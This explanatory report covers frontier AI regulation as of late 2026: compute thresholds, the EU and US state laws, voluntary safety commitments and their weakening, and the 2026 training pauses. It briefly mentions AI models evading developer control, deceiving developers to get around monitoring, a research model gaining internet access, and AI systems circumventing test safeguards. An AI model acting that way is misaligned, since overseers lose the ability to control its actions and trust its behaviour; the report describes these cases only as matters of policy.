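# Technical rules for frontier AI: evaluations, audits, capability thresholds and compute reporting

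## What do frontier AI rules cover, and which are in force?

Frontier AI rules are laws that place duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They mainly address severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have rules that apply, and New York and Illinois have enacted rules that start on 1 January 2027. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI.

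### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. This works as a description, but a company can't use it to tell whether the law will apply to a model it is about to build, and lawyers could dispute what "near the most capable" means. Legislators have therefore chosen something they can count, the number of calculations used to train the model.

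Developers train a model by feeding it large amounts of text and other data while a program gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Each step of arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of operations used to train a model is its training compute. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. The three American states use 10^26, which is ten times as much. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100, would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips, all running constantly at that speed, would take a little under four months.

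The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A capability threshold instead specifies a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen until it has working filters against that use.

To find out whether a model has reached such a level, developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an independent check of whether a developer's claims, practices and tests meet a stated standard. For example, if a developer has promised to test whether each new model can break into a simulated company network, that test is an evaluation. An outsider who checks whether the developer ran the test and reported the result honestly is doing an audit.

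### The four laws

Any rule for frontier models has to specify who it covers, what they must test, who checks the tests, what they must report, and what happens if they break the rule or a model turns out to be dangerous.

| Law | Takes effect | Applies to | Core duty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
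| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; the heaviest duties only where yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | 1 January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
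| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are similar. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026 (Davis Polk, *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. She signed it together with amendments that moved it closer to the Californian model (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). In March 2026, MLex reported that Hochul had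 signed the amending bill, which replaced the act's original text, so older summaries of the act can mislead (*New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026).

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to report on new models and on incidents start then. The duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later. During 2027, a large developer must therefore summarise the risk assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. This should cause few problems in practice, because California already requires one.

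### Who has to comply

All three states structure their definitions the same way. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data that produces general-purpose output and can be used for a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

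A start-up with a huge training budget and few customers could thus be a frontier developer without being a large one. It would still have to publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties listed in the table would not apply to it, because they cover only large frontier developers. California's clause, which Public.Law reproduces in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, has this limit, as do the equivalent clauses in New York and Illinois.

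New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating in whole or in part in the state, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities there when they do academic research. Gluck points out that California's law has neither provision. The territorial limit probably excludes very few models, because a model that anyone can use over the internet will usually be operating in New York too.

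The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of models. It places documentation duties on providers of general-purpose models of many sizes, and heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities strong enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The Act does not consider revenue. The European threshold is lower and more flexible than the American ones, but companies near it have somewhat less certainty about which duties apply. Providers whose models were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

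### Which dangers count, and what developers must test

The state laws are concerned with "catastrophic risk", and their definition is narrow. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, uses the same wording as California and Illinois. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

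- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. It covers only harm from a "single incident", so a model that helped thousands of fraudsters steal modest sums could do more than $1 billion of damage without falling under these laws, unless the thefts counted as one incident.

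The states directly require little testing. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework (a document on how it will assess and limit severe risks) that covers ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The last subject is important because a developer can use a powerful model for its own research for months before any customer sees it, and a law that applied only from release would miss that period.

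The legislature thus sets the compute threshold, while each developer sets its own capability thresholds. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any particular test, which leaves open how much testing is enough. California asks developers to describe how they "approach" the listed subjects, while New York asks how they "handle" them. Gluck thinks the difference may have no practical effect, or may mean that New York expects slightly more action. Illinois, like California, uses "approach".

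The EU Act goes further, at least on paper. A provider of a model with systemic risk must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks it finds. Much of the detail is again in a separate document, a code of practice that companies may follow to show that they comply.

### Checks, reports and consequences

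Illinois will require large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year. California and New York require a developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to disclose how far they took part in assessing each new model, but neither state requires it to hire any. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, describe the Illinois requirement as a significant step beyond the earlier laws. The audit checks whether the developer complies with the Act, so it need not involve new tests of the model. In the EU, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises providers and can evaluate models itself.

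Developers publish their framework and a report on each new model on their websites, with redactions for trade secrets and security. They report critical safety incidents confidentially to a state office, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The California governor's emergency services office (Cal OES) runs a portal for both kinds of confidential report on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. In New York and Illinois, a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a disclosure statement naming its owners and contact persons.

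Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the penalty clause now in New York's code, lists the grounds: a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident, or a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework. California's list is the same, and Illinois adds a missing audit. States can therefore enforce promises that companies once made voluntarily. The penalties are small relative to revenue, however. A large frontier developer has, by definition, revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The European maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million.

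### How the rules came about

The first American attempt to regulate frontier AI was executive order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. In California, the bill SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost $100 million or more to train and required their developers to assess specific risks, according to Mondaq's *California adopts landmark AI law*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because he considered it too restrictive and thought it might slow innovation. HSF Kramer's *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* (2025) attributes the veto to a backlash from Silicon Valley and other technology companies.

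Newsom then asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for a different approach. In a 52-page report, they recommended transparency under the motto "trust but verify", which led to SB 53. In the bill, California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislature repeated that finding almost word for word.

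### The position in December 2026

Congress has passed no comparable law. The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker, at the signing in Illinois, blamed politicians "captive to special interests". Levi and colleagues note the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law that regulates AI developers. The states have left room for a federal rule. In California and New York, a developer will be able to meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent or stricter. In Illinois, following such a standard can satisfy the whole Act, but only if the standard also requires independent audits.

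The FRONTIER Act, a bill to set federal rules for frontier AI, is pending in Congress. California lawmakers put forward several more bills on 7 December 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced AB 1 in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says in *RTFB* (2026) that it would strengthen SB 53. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit the computing power developers can devote to AI research and development and make them wait before using a new model for that work. SB 11 would impose a moratorium. None of these bills has become law, and *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White) reports that the California session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

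## Have voluntary commitments constrained developers, and why do they often fail?

Before any of these laws applied, the main limits on frontier developers were their own promises. Those promises have changed what developers test and publish, but they have a much weaker record of stopping a company from doing something it wanted to do. Four leading developers have also loosened the most demanding promise, which was to pause if their safeguards fell behind their models.

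### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
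- protect model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do;
- research the risks to society;
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far 16 companies had kept their commitments. The team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. A company earned a point where they found evidence that it had done what it promised. The two scorers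 agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

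The companies scored highest on their promise to mark AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%. Many earned those points because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights. This is one of the more important promises, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ only because Palantir gets zero in the first and full marks in the second. In both cases, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

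Companies tended to score well on commitments that suited their business. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

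A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, but the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A bigger problem is that the study has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies were already careful.

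### The AI Safety Index and the Seoul commitments

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. The institute collected material on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged these into a score for each area and then into an overall score.

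The experts could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, so their grades rely more on judgement than the yes-or-no scores of Wang and colleagues do. The institute also has a position on how fast AI should develop. But the reviewers identified specific gaps in each company's practices, and readers can check many of these gaps themselves.

The index also helps to test the later Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The table combines the institute's grades with Wang and colleagues' list of the Seoul signatories.

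| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes, as Google | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes, as Zhipu | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No |
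| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No |

Seven of the nine companies signed the Seoul commitments. Sixteen months after the deadline, five of them had published a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. Publication is the easiest part of the commitments to check, because anyone can look for a framework on a company's website.

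Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the commitment to keep. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the existing frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. A company could fully follow a framework with these gaps and never hold back a model. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on these risks. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a release against executives' wishes. At xAI, no procedure links a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

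### How developers rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the best-documented history because the company publishes a list of changes with each version. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). More dangerous abilities required a higher level, and the company was supposed to stop if it could not meet the requirements in time. PC Gamer quotes the original promise, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the current wording and the list of changes.

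| Subject and date of change | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for the next safety level, March 2025 | Define them before building models at the current level | No such commitment | Looser |
| Theft by insiders under ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Looser |
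| Pausing, February 2026 | "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling got ahead of its ability to follow its safety procedures | When in the lead, delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Looser |
| Outside review of risk reports, April 2026 | Anthropic chose the reviewers | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and approve the choice of reviewers | Tighter |
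| Staff access to fully unredacted risk reports, July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees | Looser |
| Redactions in public risk reports, July 2026 | No duty to disclose them | Disclose in general terms that it has made them | Tighter |

The largest change came in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels, the safeguards needed at each to keep risk acceptable, and a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced this with a list of steps it plans to take whatever other companies do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

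Anthropic's remaining promise to pause depends on its competitors. It applies when Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research. If Anthropic then has clear evidence that no rival will soon do the same, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, the situation that most worries people who want a pause. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

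Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy and followed its own procedure in doing so, so in that narrow sense it broke no commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely still believe it did. Their complaint is reasonable. People relied on the promise because it seemed to settle in advance what the company would do under pressure, and the company withdrew it before it faced that pressure.

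Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025. It lowered the ASL-3 security requirement just as it had to meet it, in the same month that it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by an employee. That may well be right, but no outsider had to agree before the change took effect.

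Other developers also weakened their promises to stop. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". The reviewer added that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own. Some of the same frameworks improved by becoming broader. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's now covers loss of control. All four companies signed the commitments at Seoul, where the promise not to develop a model above the threshold had no exception for what competitors do.

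### Why the promises give way

Voluntary commitments often fail partly because their wording is vague. In the White House commitments, companies promised "protecting children" without specifying what that involved. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for this because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Another scorer could reasonably have withheld the point. The study's two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of all judgements, and the researchers name ambiguous wording as a main cause.

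Capability thresholds can be vague even when a company isn't trying to escape a duty. In explaining the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reports that its capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Without knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold, nobody can tell whether the company owes the safeguards it promised.

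A company can also amend its own promise. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, but does not need its consent. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

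Companies need some freedom to amend their commitments so that they can correct mistakes. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a full round of tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. But a company has the most reason to amend a commitment when keeping it is about to become burdensome, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is fixing a mistake or avoiding an obligation.

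Outside checks are rare. The White House created no mechanism to monitor what companies did, so they were left to assess themselves. Salesforce said its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, fulfilled one commitment, but it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues did not give it the point. Meta counted its public documentation as information sharing, although it had separately promised to report publicly. Wang and colleagues did not accept that either, though they gave Meta points for information sharing on other grounds.

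The Future of Life Institute's panel found in 2026 that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI also indicated that external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Anthropic, which has promised more than most, has committed to commissioning a review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, and to giving outside reviewers access to its risk reports in certain circumstances. The yearly review does not cover whether the safeguards work.

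Finally, nobody can fine a company for breaking a White House or Seoul promise. The company risks only its reputation, which has so far been a mild deterrent. Anthropic's rewrite drew heavy criticism in February 2026. On 19 November the company made its stock market debut after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors may have cared about the rewrite and bought the shares anyway, but the criticism did not prevent the company from raising that much. The state laws now penalize large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, though the developers still write them.

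### Why competition makes restraint hard

Anthropic attributed its February rewrite to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes. A simple game shows how competition can lead developers to break a promise they would all like to keep.

Suppose developers A and B each have a new model whose safeguards aren't ready. Each can hold its model back or release it anyway. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each developer, with higher numbers being better.

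| | B holds back | B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A pushes ahead** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The two developers face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual restraint, which gives them 3 each, to a race, which gives them 1 each. But if B holds back, A gets 4 by pushing ahead and only 3 by holding back. If B pushes ahead, A gets 1 by pushing ahead and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by pushing ahead whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both push ahead and get 1 each.

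If A and B only promise each other to hold back, their payoffs stay the same, so each still does better by pushing ahead. If a regulator instead imposes a penalty worth *f* on each developer that pushes ahead, A gets 4 − *f* from pushing ahead and 3 from holding back when B holds back. When B pushes ahead, A gets 1 − *f* from pushing ahead and 0 from holding back. Holding back is better in both cases if *f* is greater than 1, and both developers then get 3 instead of the 1 they would each get without the penalty. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for a law that binds it while declining to hold back alone.

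Some developers may care enough about safety that they wouldn't want to race ahead of a careful rival. Suppose that pushing ahead while the other holds back is worth only 2. Mutual restraint is now stable, since neither developer gains by leaving it, but each still has to trust the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average, and pushing ahead is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better only if *p* is greater than one half, so a developer that prefers mutual restraint will still race if it thinks its rival probably will.

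More rivals make this worse. If five competitors each independently have an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only about 33%. In this version of the game, a reliable way to check what rivals are doing could be enough to keep developers holding back, even without a penalty.

Real companies also compete repeatedly, which can support cooperation because each company can punish a rival's defection in the next round. This works only if companies notice the defection and expect later rounds to matter. Developers train models in private, which makes defection harder to notice, and a company that expects its next model to give it a lasting lead has less reason to fear retaliation.

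Anthropic's argument is more about harm to the world than harm to itself. Its policy says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true, but only if rivals refuse to slow down, the company is more careful than those that would overtake it, and useful safety research requires the most advanced models. Any developer can persuade itself of all three, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a problem.

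### A precedent from the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried to regulate themselves under public pressure before AI companies did. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes on pollution and safety that every member had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that fell short.

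Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions figures that American factories must report to the federal government, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. They tracked member and non-member chemical companies from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. They found no evidence that membership had sped up improvement, and members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members.

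Companies in the study chose whether to belong to the trade association, and members differed from non-members in ways that the researchers could only partly adjust for. The result is still evidence against the idea that shared principles change behaviour by themselves. Companies with poor records can join a programme to improve their reputation and then do little, and without sanctions the other members cannot easily stop them.

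The chemical industry study applies only partly to AI. Both cases involve vague codes, self-assessment and a lack of penalties. But there are fewer frontier developers than there were chemical companies, and a small group can monitor its members more easily. Early signatories of the White House commitments also scored higher than later ones, so the AI commitments did not mainly attract companies seeking protection from criticism, at least at first.

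Researchers would also struggle to repeat the study for AI. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because every large factory had to report its emissions on the same terms. AI developers have no comparable measure of danger that they must all report, and most of the leading ones signed the same promises, which leaves few non-signers to compare them with. The worst AI risks are also rare events, unlike pollution that factories release every year, so a developer with poor safeguards could go years without a visible failure.

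### What voluntary practice achieved

Voluntary frameworks did change some practices. Anthropic reports that its policy led it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had made these safeguards a condition of launching more capable models and put them into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies built similar filters. This is Anthropic's account of its own success, but outsiders can verify parts of it, such as the order in which the frameworks appeared.

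The larger achievement of voluntary commitments was to give legislators something to write into law. Anthropic counts the framework requirements in California, New York and the EU among its policy's successes. Companies had already chosen to write about most of the subjects that California's SB 53 requires a framework to cover. Legislators could require these things with some confidence that developers could do them, because several already had.

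Laws based on industry practice can have the same gaps as that practice. Companies set their own capability thresholds before the state laws were passed, and they still do under those laws.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its model training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI describes the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and says it now runs frontier training without live internet access.

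Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to safety projects. Customers kept access to its existing models, but *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company postponed some product launches. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety".

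These events are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the payoff table. Leading developers held back, at some loss to themselves, without a law requiring it or a matching promise from every rival. A pause of a few weeks probably hurts a company much less than the table implies, because the company keeps selling its current models and may lose little of its competitive position. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion, which made a delay easier to afford, although new shareholders might have preferred faster progress.

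The pauses are weaker evidence that commitments work. A commitment constrains a company when the company stops despite wanting to continue. OpenAI paused in response to a failure of its own containment, and Anthropic paused without an incident. Each company decided when to stop, for how long, and what would be enough to start again, so Anthropic could have gone ahead in November instead of delaying. No outsider could have ordered or extended either pause.

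Amodei does not rely on voluntary delay. In the same essay, Ortutay reports, he called a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. He also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a wider slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers applied only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that each could verify.

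### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron launched the newest set of promises, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The list stayed open, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries, but omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

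The Call adds useful commitments to the earlier ones. Developers commit to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which earlier commitments largely left out. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format that allows comparison, create a shared public repository, and share information on serious incidents. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. If the signatories follow through, they will solve part of the difficulty of checking compliance that weakened the White House commitments.

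The commitment on independent evaluation is again loosely worded. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows little outside testing could comply without changing anything. The stated aims also differ between official copies. The version on the French president's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian copy omits the word.

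The Paris Call has no deadlines, no penalties and no common limit on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks enforcement power, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it. In one respect, it asks for less than the companies promised at Seoul, where they agreed to set thresholds and not to develop a model that exceeded them. In Paris they agreed to have a way of switching a model off, but did not state when they would use it.

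Only weeks earlier, in September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders pointed to recent cases of AI systems circumventing the safeguards around their tests. The Paris signatories cite that call as groundwork for their own declaration but do not repeat its demand for mandatory testing.

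## Should the law set the safety standard, or should developers write their own?

The mandatory testing that 21 national leaders called for in September could take several legal forms. A legislature can tell a developer which test to run, set a result that the model must achieve, or require the developer to write and follow its own testing plan. California, New York and Illinois mostly chose the last option. In November 2026 a California government report recommended that the state also set its own minimum standards.

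### One duty written in three ways

Lawyers call a duty prescriptive if it requires a specified action, and outcome-based if it requires a specified result. Scholars of regulation often use "management-based" for a duty to write a plan and follow it. The table uses invented rules to show how each type could address the risk that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Real rules would be longer.

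| Kind of duty | What the law might require | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Before release, have 100 people with no biology training attempt a fixed list of harmless laboratory tasks, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine, and send the state the results | Whether the trial took place, with the right tasks, the right number of people and the right version of the model |
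| Outcome-based | Do not release a model that raises a novice's success rate on those tasks by more than 5 percentage points over a search engine | Whether the model stays under the limit, which somebody has to measure |
| Management-based | Publish a plan for finding out whether the model could help with a biological weapon and for what to do if it could, then follow the plan | Whether the developer did what its plan describes |

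Compliance with the prescriptive rule is the easiest to check, but a developer could run the trial, get an alarming result, report it and release the model anyway. If biologists later decide the listed tasks were the wrong ones, the developer still has to run them until somebody changes the rule.

The outcome-based rule comes closest to what the public wants and lets the developer choose how to meet the limit, but the outcome is hard to measure. Suppose the true success rates are 10% with a search engine and 15% with the model. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points either way, so an inspector could not tell whether the model had helped. The trial would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference, with the usual 5% allowance for false alarms.

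Under the management-based rule, the inspector's job depends on what the developer wrote in its plan. If the developer promised a trial with at least 100 novices before each new model, the inspector can count the participants, but a promise of "appropriate testing" leaves almost nothing to check.

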